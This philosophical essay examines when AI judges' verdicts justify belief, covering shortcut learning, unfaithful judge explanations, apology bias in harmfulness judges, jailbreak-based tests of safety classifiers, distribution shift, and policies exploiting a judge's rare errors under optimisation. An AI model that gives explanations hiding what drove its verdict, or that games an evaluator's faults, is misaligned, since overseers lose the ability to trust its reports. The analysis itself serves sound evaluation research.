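With an AI judge, the hard part is identifying the field. A thermometer can only show temperatures on its printed scale, but a language model will return a verdict on an algebra solution, a tax return or a sonnet in the same confident prose. The judge in the earlier example, which checks algebra but can't detect a misquoted theorem, would not easily be wrong about whether the algebra is right, but it could easily be wrong about whether the whole solution is right. A user who sees only the word "correct" can't tell which of these claims she may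 believe.

Sosa treats testimony much like instrument readings. In both cases, he thinks, the reliability of the source justifies the belief. The philosopher Stephen Wright objects that we can take attitudes towards people that we can't coherently take towards instruments. Someone might resent a friend who gave careless directions, but it makes no sense to resent a thermometer. Wright argues that because of this difference, testimony can justify a belief in a way that an instrument can't, so reliability doesn't fully explain why we may believe what people tell us.

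A language model's verdict looks like testimony because it comes in sentences, often with reasons. But if the kind of attitudes Wright has in mind make no more sense towards a judge than towards a thermometer, the extra justification is missing, and the user's only reason to believe the verdict is the judge's reliability. When a verdict begins with an assurance that the judge has checked every step, that assurance supports the verdict only to the extent that the judge has been right after writing such things.

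## Can an accurate judge be right for the wrong reasons?

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Jonathan Vandenburgh argues that a model can be reliable without giving its users knowledge. His main example is AI that seemed very good at detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays but relied partly on the patient's position in the image.

### The Covid detector

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors of Covid in X-rays the same way several earlier studies had. They took 408 X-rays of Covid patients from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of people without Covid from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore also distinguished the X-rays with Covid from those without. The detectors did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive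 performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

The team then altered X-rays to find out what the detectors relied on. The detectors rated Covid as more likely when the team either moved the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image or pasted in the style of left-right marker that was more common on the Covid images. Neither change has anything to do with illness. The lungs sometimes affected the result too, but the team concluded that real signs of Covid explained only a minority of the detectors' success. Some of the shortcuts also worked in Spain, where Covid patients again tended to be positioned differently in the image. Shortcuts may therefore explain part of the detectors' remaining success at new hospitals.

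Vandenburgh compares a correct diagnosis from such a detector to a conclusion based on bare statistical evidence, as when someone blames a bus company for a crash only because it runs most of the buses in town. The figures make the conclusion probable, but they have no direct connection with this particular crash. Similarly, a patient's position may correlate with Covid across a collection of X-rays without having any connection with that patient's lungs. He finds this comparison closer than that of a correct reading from a stopped clock. Reading clocks is a good way to tell the time, and someone who reads a stopped one is unlucky in the clock she finds. The Covid detector isn't broken, but its method relies on luck because whether its answer is right depends partly on how the patient was standing.

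Part of his explanation is that developers usually train models to give accurate answers, regardless of how the models reach them. He grants that this training sometimes leads a model to the right features anyway.

The contrast with the clock depends on how we describe the method. If the method is "reading this clock", the fault is inside the method, as it is with the detector. But testing exposes the clock's fault more easily. A stopped clock shows the right minute only twice a day, so anyone who checks it at random times will soon notice the fault. The detector's shortcut is correlated with Covid in the images from its original sources, so checking more of those images will only confirm its good record. The judge that responds to numbered steps and not to algebra has a good record for the same reason.

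### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

The Covid detectors gave no reasons. Many AI judges do, which suggests the simpler check of reading their reasons to see whether they are good. Wang, Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked on the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, did this on a large scale in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026).

The study started with 1,000 pairs of responses, covering general conversation, code, science and several languages. People had already chosen the better response in each pair and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped vague remarks, and the researchers kept pairs with three to seven points. Each judge had to list five reasons, in order of importance, before giving its verdict. Another language model compared the judge's reasons with the human points and scored each match from 0 to 1. A score of 1 meant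 the judge had made the same point with the same evidence, while a vague remark scored 0.

The team calls the resulting measure rationale consistency:

RC = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / nₖ)

Here N is the number of comparisons, nₖ is the number of human points in comparison k, and Sₖ is the highest total score from pairing the judge's reasons with those points. Each reason can be paired with only one point, so a judge can't get credit for several points with one broad remark. The result is roughly the average share of human points that the judge also made.

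In one comparison, a user asked for short advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress, and set a limit of 100. People preferred response B. They noted that response A never mentioned the name Tips, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B. o3-mini praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading, which promised advertisements under 100 characters, but made none of these four points. o3 made three of them, noting that A broke the limit and omitted the name and that B left out playing in advance.

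Both models gave the correct verdict on this pair. But o3-mini's praise for the heading is worrying, because a response could have the same heading and still break the limit.

The team tested 19 models this way. More accurate models generally had higher rationale consistency, with exceptions such as o3-mini, which was about as accurate as o3 but had almost 50% lower rationale consistency. The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. That term usually refers to a model that hides its aims, and nothing in these results suggests that the judges were hiding anything.

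### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

The same team then trained judges in two ways. In the first, a judge received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the human verdict and 0 if it didn't. In the second, the team multiplied this reward by a score for the judge's reasons. The score was higher if the judge included more of the points humans had made and put them nearer the top of its list. A judge that reached the right verdict but gave poor reasons therefore received little reward.

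Before training, rationale consistency was 25%. It fell to 21% when the team rewarded only verdicts and rose to 37% when they rewarded reasons as well. Rewarding only verdicts also raised the share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other, from about 18% to 62%. Rewarding both almost eliminated such reasons.

The judges trained on reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. The team tested them on RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge can tell subtle errors from differences in style, and JudgeBench, which has hard questions about knowledge and reasoning.

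| Judge | Benchmark | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

These gains are more informative than the rise from 25% to 37%, since the second method directly rewarded judges for making the same points as humans. On creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons, rationale consistency barely rose, from 24% to 25%. It fell to 17%, however, when the team rewarded only verdicts. It is also unclear why the verdicts improved. A list of specific points teaches a judge more than a preference for A or B alone, so the judge may have learned to spot more errors whether or not its written reasons determine its verdict.

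### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

Someone can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different, bad reason. A juror might hear conclusive evidence against a defendant but vote to convict because he dislikes her face. Epistemologists use "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reason a person actually holds it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues that we should look for a similar link between what language models do and how they explain it. When models adjusted compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, their rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. When they adjusted the settings used to train other models, it was 30 points lower.

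Wang and colleagues found a similar gap. When they rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

The clearest evidence about judges comes from changing an irrelevant detail, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories, with invented labels about each text's origin, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date than when the dates were swapped. None of its explanations mentioned the dates. On the stories, the same swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either.

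One could defend a judge that prefers a recent answer to a factual question, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. That defence is weaker for stories, and in either case an honest explanation would mention the date. A judge can also mention a feature that has little effect on its verdict. Qwen3-235B mentioned the writers' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on the factual questions, but swapping those labels changed its choices by only 3 points. A judge's explanation may therefore not show which features affected its verdict.

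Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same. They showed judges two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older method, and added correct labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. The judges' explanations shifted substantially with the labels. If the explanation changes while the summaries and the verdict stay the same, it is hard to believe that both explanations report what determined the verdict. The team reduced the problem by having judges write notes with quotations, locking the notes, and then having the judges score the summaries from the notes alone.

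Checking that a judge's reasons support its verdict also doesn't help much. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts, and asking for reasons did not consistently make the judges agree more with people.

This limits what rationale consistency can show about a single verdict, whether the consistency is high or low. o3 may have chosen B for some reason other than the three good points it listed. One of those points counted against B, so it can't be why o3 chose B. And o3-mini may have detected that A was too long without listing it.

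### Are the human reasons the right standard?

Methods that compare a judge's reasons with a reference list of human reasons can also mark the judge down for giving a good reason that no person mentioned. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Judging the Justification*, and add that a judge's explanation can resemble the human one and still rest on false claims.

Their own method scores an explanation without comparing it to a human one. The first part measures soundness, or whether the claims are true of the two responses and the inferences follow. The second measures coverage, or whether the explanation addresses the most important differences. The third measures whether the supported claims are enough to justify the verdict. The final score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a very low score on one part pulls it down. A judge based on Qwen3-8B and trained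 with these scores was 76.2% accurate on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for a version that learned from verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, where the team counted only answers that were right in both orders of presentation, the first judge scored 52.0% and the verdict-only version 48.3%.

These results suggest that reasons can help in training even when they don't have to match anyone else's. But the method needs another language model to decide which differences matter most, so it avoids relying on human reasons only by relying on that model's opinion, which may also be wrong.

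A similar doubt applies to the scores in the Qwen study, because an AI did the matching. Wang and colleagues repeated the matching with a second model and got almost identical scores, with an R² of 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The choice between these two models therefore makes little difference to the scores, but both could make the same mistake, such as giving too much credit for similar wording. The team also read 93 of the human explanations that GPT-5 had split into points and found the points faithful to the originals, but this check didn't cover the matches.

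The figure of 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two careful people would give the same reasons. If two editors agreed that one essay was better but shared only half of their reasons, we wouldn't conclude that either of them was right by luck. And each judge could list only five reasons, so it could never match all the points in a comparison that had six or seven. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is therefore stronger evidence than the low scores overall, because both models faced the same comparisons under the same rules and one of them made far fewer of the points that people thought important.

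### An irrelevant feature that never causes an error

Suppose we could see inside a judge and found that it really did use an irrelevant feature. Even that would not show that its verdicts were lucky. Vandenburgh gives a toy model whose task is to say whether x is 0 or 1. Its inputs are x and a second number y, also 0 or 1, which has nothing to do with the answer. The model calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

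and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. When x and y are both 1, z is 1.3, and y has contributed 0.3 of that. A tool that explains the model's answers could reasonably report that y played a part. Yet the model is never wrong, because y can only raise z when x is already 1. Its answers are therefore safe in the epistemological sense.

Suppose the model calculates x + 0.6y instead and keeps the same threshold. This small change gives it a real fault.

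| x | y | x + 0.3xy | Answer | x + 0.6y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

If x and y were equal in every test case, both models would get a perfect score, and an explanation tool would flag y in both. To tell them apart, we need a case where x is 0 and y is 1. Testing the Covid detectors posed a similar problem. The test images came from the same two sources as the training images, so few of them showed a patient without Covid in the position typical of a Covid patient.

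A strange-looking explanation is therefore a reason to investigate a judge. The next step is to change the suspicious feature and see whether the verdict becomes wrong, which is easy when the feature is a few words of text.

### The apology effect

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 harmfulness judges to choose the less harmful of two chatbot answers or call a tie. In one test, one answer was a copy of the other with an apology added at the start. For example, a user asked for ten tweets supporting the conspiracy theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. One answer contained only the tweets, and the other began with an apology and a statement that a chatbot could not respond to this, followed by the same tweets.

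The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with the apology by up to 98 percentage points, and GPT-4o favoured it by 83. Command R Plus called nearly every pair a tie, while Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an answer containing an apology is usually harmless. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the harmless answers in a test set contained an apology, a judge could do well on the usual test, agreement with human labels, just by spotting apologies. In their data, larger judges agreed with people more often than smaller ones but were not consistently better at ignoring such irrelevant wording.

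The figure of 98 points describes an unusual situation, in which two answers are identical except for an apology, so even a very slight preference for apologies will settle the verdict every time. Answers from different chatbots usually differ in many ways, and a slight preference then matters only if the answers are otherwise nearly equal. In a more realistic test, the researchers added apologies to all the answers from one of two chatbots, which changed that chatbot's share of wins by up to 15 points. That is enough to reverse a comparison between two similar chatbots, and a developer who saw only the final result could not tell that apologies had decided it. The judges in this study are now old, and newer ones may do better.

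### Strange error

Two judges with the same error rate can make different kinds of mistakes. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) imagine an oncologist who has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI that has been right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only reliability matters, we are more justified in believing the AI than the oncologist.

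Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject this conclusion, drawing on an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger is almost always right about whether a picture shows a cube, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks that even a rare mistake of this kind should undermine our confidence in Roger's other beliefs about cubes. We know roughly what mistakes to expect from human experts because we make similar ones ourselves. We lack this knowledge about AI models, so a count of their errors leaves out more than a count of a doctor's errors does.

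Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error by two conditions. It results from a change in the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant to the task, and people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong. In a famous example, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and a model labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors also occur with unaltered photographs.

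Suppose two AI judges each make 50 mistakes on 1,000 proofs. The first makes mistakes only on long proofs with a subtle gap. The second accepts a few proofs that begin with the claim that 2 equals 3. A mathematician using the first judge can send long proofs to a colleague and trust the judge with the rest, but if she uses the second, she doesn't know which proofs to send.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a yes-or-no answer can be radically wrong, because the only wrong answer is the opposite of the right one. This would seem to rule out radical errors by most AI judges, and even in their own chemotherapy example. But how bad a wrong verdict looks also depends on what the judge was grading. Accepting a proof that begins with 2 = 3 is harder to understand than accepting one with a hidden gap, even though the verdict is "correct" both times. A judge that lists flaws has more room for strange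 errors, since it can describe flaws that no reader would recognise.

Humphreys suggests that we count a model as reliable only if its answers could never be wrong by more than a fixed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two problems with this. No amount of testing can prove that a model will never exceed the limit, and enforcing it could mean giving up a very accurate model for one that makes more mistakes of a familiar kind. That would be a bad choice if the mistakes are equally harmful.

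Vandenburgh replies that people make strange errors too. Mistaking a papier-mâché façade for a barn is also bizarre, if we think about what the two objects are made of. He thinks it matters how likely a user is to meet such an error, not how odd the error is. A judge that would accept "2 = 3" can still give a mathematician knowledge if proofs like that almost never reach it.

This seems right about knowledge, but it makes the likelihood of strange errors important, and that is hard to estimate. If a judge struggles with long proofs, the mathematician can check whether hers is long. But if its mistakes follow no pattern she can recognise, she can only go by how often they occurred in earlier tests, whose proofs may have been quite unlike hers.

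## Does a judge's measured accuracy carry over to new inputs?

A judge that was right about 95% of the proofs in a test may be more or less than 95% likely to be right about the next one. The next proof belongs to many groups at once, such as long proofs, proofs in number theory and proofs written by a particular policy, and the judge may do well on some of these groups and badly on others. This is the generality problem, which philosophers have discussed mainly as an objection to reliabilism.

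### One verdict, many processes

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) begins with Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Reliabilism counts her belief as justified if a reliable process produced it. But only a type of process can have a success rate, and the one-off events in her eyes and brain belong to endlessly many types. They are a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more so. Because she is looking through a pane of glass, they are also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable. Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

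Anyone who builds a test set for an AI judge also has to choose which type of process to measure. This is an inference from Conee and Feldman's argument, which concerns people's beliefs. A test on 1,000 assorted proofs and a test on 100 long proofs measure the success rates of different types of process. The judge might score 96% on the first and 70% on the second, and both figures could be correct. Someone with a long proof then has to decide which figure applies to it. Narrowing the group further doesn't settle this, because the narrowest group contains only that proof, and the judge's success rate on it is either 100% or 0%.

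Conee and Feldman require a solution to be a general rule rather than a case-by-case choice, to give plausible results, and not to covertly rely on some other theory of justification. They then examine where such a rule might come from.

Everyday descriptions of how a belief was formed are too coarse to show how much to trust it. A hasty glance is enough to see a tree in the yard but not to count its leaves, so "hasty glance" groups together beliefs that deserve very different amounts of trust. Test sets with labels such as "maths" or "code" group a judge's verdicts together in the same way.

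Psychology might offer a more exact way to identify the process behind a belief. William Alston proposed that each belief comes from one function actually at work in the mind, which takes features of experience as inputs and produces beliefs. Conee and Feldman reply that many such functions are at work at once, some covering only maples and others covering trees in general. Choosing the narrowest can make nonsensical reasoning count as reliable. Suppose Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves like that, the narrow process leading from such a leaf to this belief is always right.

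Mark Heller suggested that the context in which someone calls a process reliable determines which type of process they mean. Sometimes it does. Suppose a man says he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key, and that only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, we know he means jump-starting. But usually nobody has listed the options, and a speaker can be mistaken about which process was used. Someone might dismiss Smith's belief about a bird because she only glimpsed it in bad light, when she had recognised it by its song.

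Juan Comesaña later proposed defining the process by the believer's evidence. An engineer who sees only the word "correct" has the same evidence for every output the judge accepts, so this definition gives one very broad type. James Beebe proposed dividing a process until further division makes no statistical difference to how often it succeeds. A careful tester does something similar when she reports long and short proofs separately. But given enough detail, one can always separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones, and then every type again has a success rate of 100% or 0%.

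Conee and Feldman conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless. Bishop replies that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, so the problem is no reason to prefer a rival theory. According to the overview of the debate on PhilArchive, it remains open whether any proposed solution is satisfactory.

An engineer has an easier task than a reliabilist, who needs a rule for every belief that anyone might hold. The engineer only needs a group of outputs that suits her purpose, and the obvious choice is the outputs she will send to the judge.

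### What a test score guarantees

If the test cases are a random sample of those outputs, statistics gives her a real guarantee. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define a model's accuracy as the probability that it is right about a case drawn at random from some distribution, which here means a particular mix of inputs. The score on a test drawn from the same distribution is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how often the estimate will be far off:

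P(|score − accuracy| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²)

Here N is the number of test cases and δ is the size of the gap. With 1,000 cases, there is less than a 1.4% chance that the score is off by five percentage points or more. With 15 cases, the formula's upper limit on that chance is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The guarantee fails if the new inputs come from a different distribution than the test cases. It also fails if the developer used the test cases to choose or adjust the judge, because she will tend to choose a version that happened to do well on them. Grote and colleagues therefore stress that developers can use a test set only once.

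Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives an example. A judge rated the quality of code in software directories from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, it gave exactly the reference score for 80% of them, but on the full set of 54 it did so for only 51.9%. These percentages correspond to 12 directories out of 15 and 28 out of 54. If the 15 were among the 54, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (Wahi elsewhere gives the size of the tuning set as 10, which would make it 20 of 44, or 45%.)

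Tuning on so few cases could explain much of this drop. A judge that matches 60% of directories in the long run will match at least 12 out of 15 about 9% of the time, and someone who tries many versions has many chances to get such a score. The 51.9% may also be slightly too high, because it was the best of six versions tried on the full set.

The labels are another possible cause. Senior engineers scored only the 15 directories. A language model scored the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, so some of the mismatches may be that model's mistakes rather than the judge's.

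### The hospital where SARS is common

Even accuracy measured on an untouched test set is weak evidence of accuracy on a different mix of inputs. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh imagines a model that distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people very well but also reports Covid when a patient has SARS, a related disease. This fault hardly matters where almost nobody has SARS, but the model will often be wrong in a hospital where SARS is fairly common.

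Vandenburgh also draws the stronger conclusion that none of the model's Covid diagnoses in that hospital are safe, not even the correct ones. The doctor of a patient who really has Covid is in the same position as Henry among the fake barns, because the patient could easily have been a SARS patient instead, and the model's diagnosis would still have been Covid.

To say what "easily" means here, Vandenburgh treats the patient as a random draw from the local population. An error is close if its probability, given the model's output, passes some threshold:

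P(SARS | the model reports Covid) > threshold

This differs from Pritchard's idea of closeness, under which a lottery win is close no matter how improbable. The advantage of using probability is that we can estimate it by counting cases. Vandenburgh doesn't say where the threshold lies, but reliabilists are no more exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), they say only that a process must be right a good deal more than half the time.

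Comparing the inputs themselves can give the wrong measure of closeness. A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, so the distance between two images could be defined as the average difference between corresponding pixels. Vandenburgh gives two examples of how this fails. In the first, the patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to the left, but nearly every pixel might then have been different. In the second, the image is exactly the same, but the patient doesn't have Covid and someone has hacked the hospital's records to replace her X-ray. The distance between the images is zero, even though a great deal would have had to change for this to happen.

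Similarity is hard to measure for text too. Two proofs can contain the same mathematics but share almost no sentences, and deleting the word "not" from a proof can turn a true statement into a false one. This also complicates a proposal that Grote and colleagues describe, in which a belief can count as reliably formed if the model is reliable for inputs similar to the actual one. The proposal needs a measure of similarity, and the obvious measures are poor.

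### The same judge with a different mix of answers

The arithmetic behind the SARS case applies to any judge that mistakes one kind of wrong answer for a right one. Suppose a judge grading physics problems accepts 95% of correct answers, 90% of answers that give the right number in the wrong unit, and 2% of other wrong answers. The wrong-unit answers are rare in the test but become common later, perhaps because the company starts using a different policy.

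| Kind of answer | Judge accepts | Number in the test | Accepted | Number in later use | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 500 | 475 | 500 | 475 |
| Right number, wrong unit | 90% | 10 | 9 | 200 | 180 |
| Wrong in some other way | 2% | 490 | about 10 | 300 | 6 |
| Total | | 1,000 | about 494 | 1,000 | 661 |

In the test, an accepted answer is correct 96% of the time (475 out of 494). In later use, the figure is 72% (475 out of 661). The judge has not changed, and it treats each kind of answer exactly as before. If c, u and w are the shares of correct, wrong-unit and other wrong answers, then

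P(correct | accepted) = 0.95c / (0.95c + 0.90u + 0.02w)

Even a small shift can matter. If half the answers are still correct, a 5% share of wrong-unit answers lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct to just below 90%. A shift can also raise that share. If the policy improves so that 90% of its answers are correct, with 1% in the wrong unit and 9% wrong in some other way, 99% of accepted answers are correct.

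A judge's false positive rate can change on new inputs because it is an average over whatever wrong answers turn up. In this example it rises from about 4% to 37%, while the true positive rate stays at 95%. People often treat both rates as fixed properties of a judge. An engineer who did so, knowing only the 4% figure and that half the answers were still correct, would expect no change in the judge's accuracy.

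If the tester had recorded each kind of wrong answer separately, the engineer could put the new shares into the formula. But the test contained only ten wrong-unit answers, and the judge accepted nine of them. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 60% to 98%, so she could predict only that between 70% and 79% of accepted answers would be correct. She would also have to assume that the new wrong-unit answers fool the judge as often as the old ones did.

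On Vandenburgh's proposal, the engineer asks how likely an accepted answer is to have the wrong unit. That probability is 2% in the test and 27% in later use. If the threshold for a close error is, say, 5%, the error is remote in the test and close in later use. All 661 acceptances in later use therefore give her unsafe beliefs, including the 475 that are right.

### Lotteries and many small errors

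A threshold on probability gives the wrong result for lotteries. Lottie's ticket had one chance in a million of winning, which is below any sensible threshold. Her belief that it lost would count as safe, though most people deny that she knows it. Lowering the threshold enough to exclude her belief would exclude too much, because readers also couldn't know a result from a newspaper that misprints one in a million.

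Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, answers by applying the threshold only to errors in the causal link between a fact and the evidence for it. His example is someone who sees a sheep, but the same formula fits a judge. Let C mean that the answer is correct and V that the judge accepts it. Then

V = (C and not I) or T

where I is anything that stops the judge from accepting a correct answer and T is anything other than correctness that makes it accept, such as a familiar number with the wrong unit. Someone who believes C because of V may ignore T on two conditions: T must be improbable given the verdict, and T must not be what happened in this case.

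Lottie can't use this permission. Her only evidence is the odds, which the draw did not affect, so there is no causal link for an error to interrupt. The possibility that she won therefore stays relevant, however improbable. Someone who reads the result in a newspaper may ignore the small chance of a misprint, because the draw helped to cause their evidence.

This version also distinguishes between two judges with the same error rate. Suppose a policy is right 99.9% of the time. One judge accepts everything the policy writes, while another checks the answers and is wrong equally rarely. The first judge never accepts an answer because it is correct, so its acceptances fail both conditions, while the second judge's can pass. But to apply the conditions, we have to know something about what makes a judge accept an answer, whereas part of the threshold's appeal was that we only had to count errors.

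Another difficulty is that the threshold applies to each error separately, as Vandenburgh acknowledges in a note. If 50 people say they will come to a party and each has a 10% chance of not turning up, the chance that all 50 come is about 0.5%. Yet if 10% counts as negligible, the belief that they will all come can pass his test. Similarly, a judge could have 20 unrelated faults, each responsible for 2% of its acceptances. No single fault would reach a threshold of 5%, but 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If we describe the 20 faults as one, "accepting a wrong answer", the total is far above the threshold. The result depends on how finely we divide the errors, which is the generality problem again.

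The word "local" raises the same problem. Vandenburgh takes the relevant probability to be the frequency one would find by sampling from one's surroundings, but he grants that how surroundings affect knowledge is a complex question. If all the wrong-unit answers are about electric circuits, an accepted answer about pendulums has a much higher chance of being correct than the 72% for the whole batch, and one about circuits has a lower chance. The engineer would do best to use the narrowest group that she can recognise in advance and for which she has enough test cases. This is a compromise, since narrower groups contain fewer cases.

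### A coin flip for harmfulness judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is a large test of how accurately harmfulness judges classify new inputs. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to four open models. They used five methods to get the models to comply, from asking directly to adding strings of characters that a search program had found to work. People rated the answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. They then compared these labels with the verdicts of four specialised judges, treating "harmful" as the positive verdict.

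The researchers considered three kinds of shift. Methods for forcing compliance can distort a model's answers, models differ in how they write, and some topics are harder to judge than others, as subtle propaganda may be harder than explicit violence. For the first two, they used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right half the time. Many judges did little better. When the researchers asked the models directly, HarmBench's own judge correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

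Moving the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" did not solve the problem. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge gave a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack method, compared with 50% for random scoring.

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. It gives the number of human labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first figure matches the sum of the 2,370 labels the researchers made and the 4,272 they commissioned. It also describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts imply the reverse, which fits the researchers' remark that low ratings were the most common. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy on all 100 requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

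How the researchers chose the answers matters more. They labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved a great deal of work, because most attempts end in a plain refusal that any judge can classify correctly, but it also removed nearly all the easy cases. StrongREJECT had misclassified the harmless answers that remained, so other judges were probably more likely than average to misclassify them too.

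Suppose a judge sees 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are plain refusals and 1,000 are answers that StrongREJECT would flag. If it is right about all the refusals and about 55% of the flagged answers, its overall accuracy is about 95.5%. A developer could truthfully report that figure, while these researchers would report 55% for the same judge. The first figure is the share of all verdicts that are right, but someone deciding whether a flagged answer is really harmful needs something closer to the second.

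This selection makes it hard to tell how much of the poor accuracy comes from the shifts. Direct requests involve no distorting attack, yet they produced some of the Llama-3.1-8B answers that were hardest to judge, which suggests that the selection caused much of the poor accuracy. The differences between models and between methods are better evidence of shift, since all the answers went through the same filter. The study also can't show how often judges miss harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed too.

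People labelled responses by whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so a judge that looks for usable instructions could disagree with them without making a mistake. The four judges were also specialised models from around 2024, so the results may not apply to the much stronger general models available now.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of style more directly. They tested commonly used harmfulness judges on the same dataset with small changes in presentation, such as a different writing style. These changes raised the false negative rate, here the share of harmful outputs that a judge calls harmless, by as much as 0.24. In that worst case, the judge missed another 24 of every 100 harmful outputs. Harder requests can't explain the increase, because the dataset stayed the same.

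### Judges that did well on new material

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. The best judge that Wang and colleagues trained on both verdicts and reasons was right more than 80% of the time on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which other researchers built. But neither benchmark contains answers from a policy optimized to score well with the judge.

The judges for *AMA-Bench* and *EUDAIMONIA* agreed well with people, and the researchers checked each judge on the task they were using it for, so the new inputs differed less from the tested ones. Reference answers like those the *AMA-Bench* judge received probably also make a judge less vulnerable to a change in the mix of inputs, because a wrong unit is easier to spot beside the right one.

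*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes keeping only requests whose answers are easier to judge. On the best 41 of the 100 requests, the judges' average accuracy rose to 70%, and these requests stayed easier to judge across the different models and attacks. But the researchers picked the 41 because the judges had done well on them, so the 70% is probably too high for the same reason as Wahi's 80%. Dropping the harder requests also changes what the test measures. A developer learns less about how a model responds to those requests, which people will still make.

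## Why does optimising against a judge make its rare errors common?

Researchers usually test a judge on outputs that nobody has selected based on how the judge rates them. In use, the judge's verdicts often determine which outputs people see, or which kinds of output a policy learns to write. Either way, the outputs it accepts become more common, including those it accepts by mistake.

Here, an exploit is a wrong output that gets a very good verdict because of a fault in the judge, even if nobody produced it on purpose. If 1 output in 1,000 is an exploit, a test on 1,000 random outputs has a 37% chance of containing none. If the test does contain one, the mistake lowers the judge's measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Few developers would worry about that, and they would be right not to worry if they sent the judge only random outputs.

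### Choosing the best of many samples

The simplest kind of optimisation leaves the policy unchanged. A developer samples N outputs for the same task, has the judge score them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. If exploits outscore everything else, the developer keeps an exploit whenever the sample contains one. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

which is 1.6% for 16 samples and 63% for 1,000. The judge and the policy are the same in both cases. An engineer who sees only the winner of 1,000 samples will usually be looking at a wrong answer with a top score.

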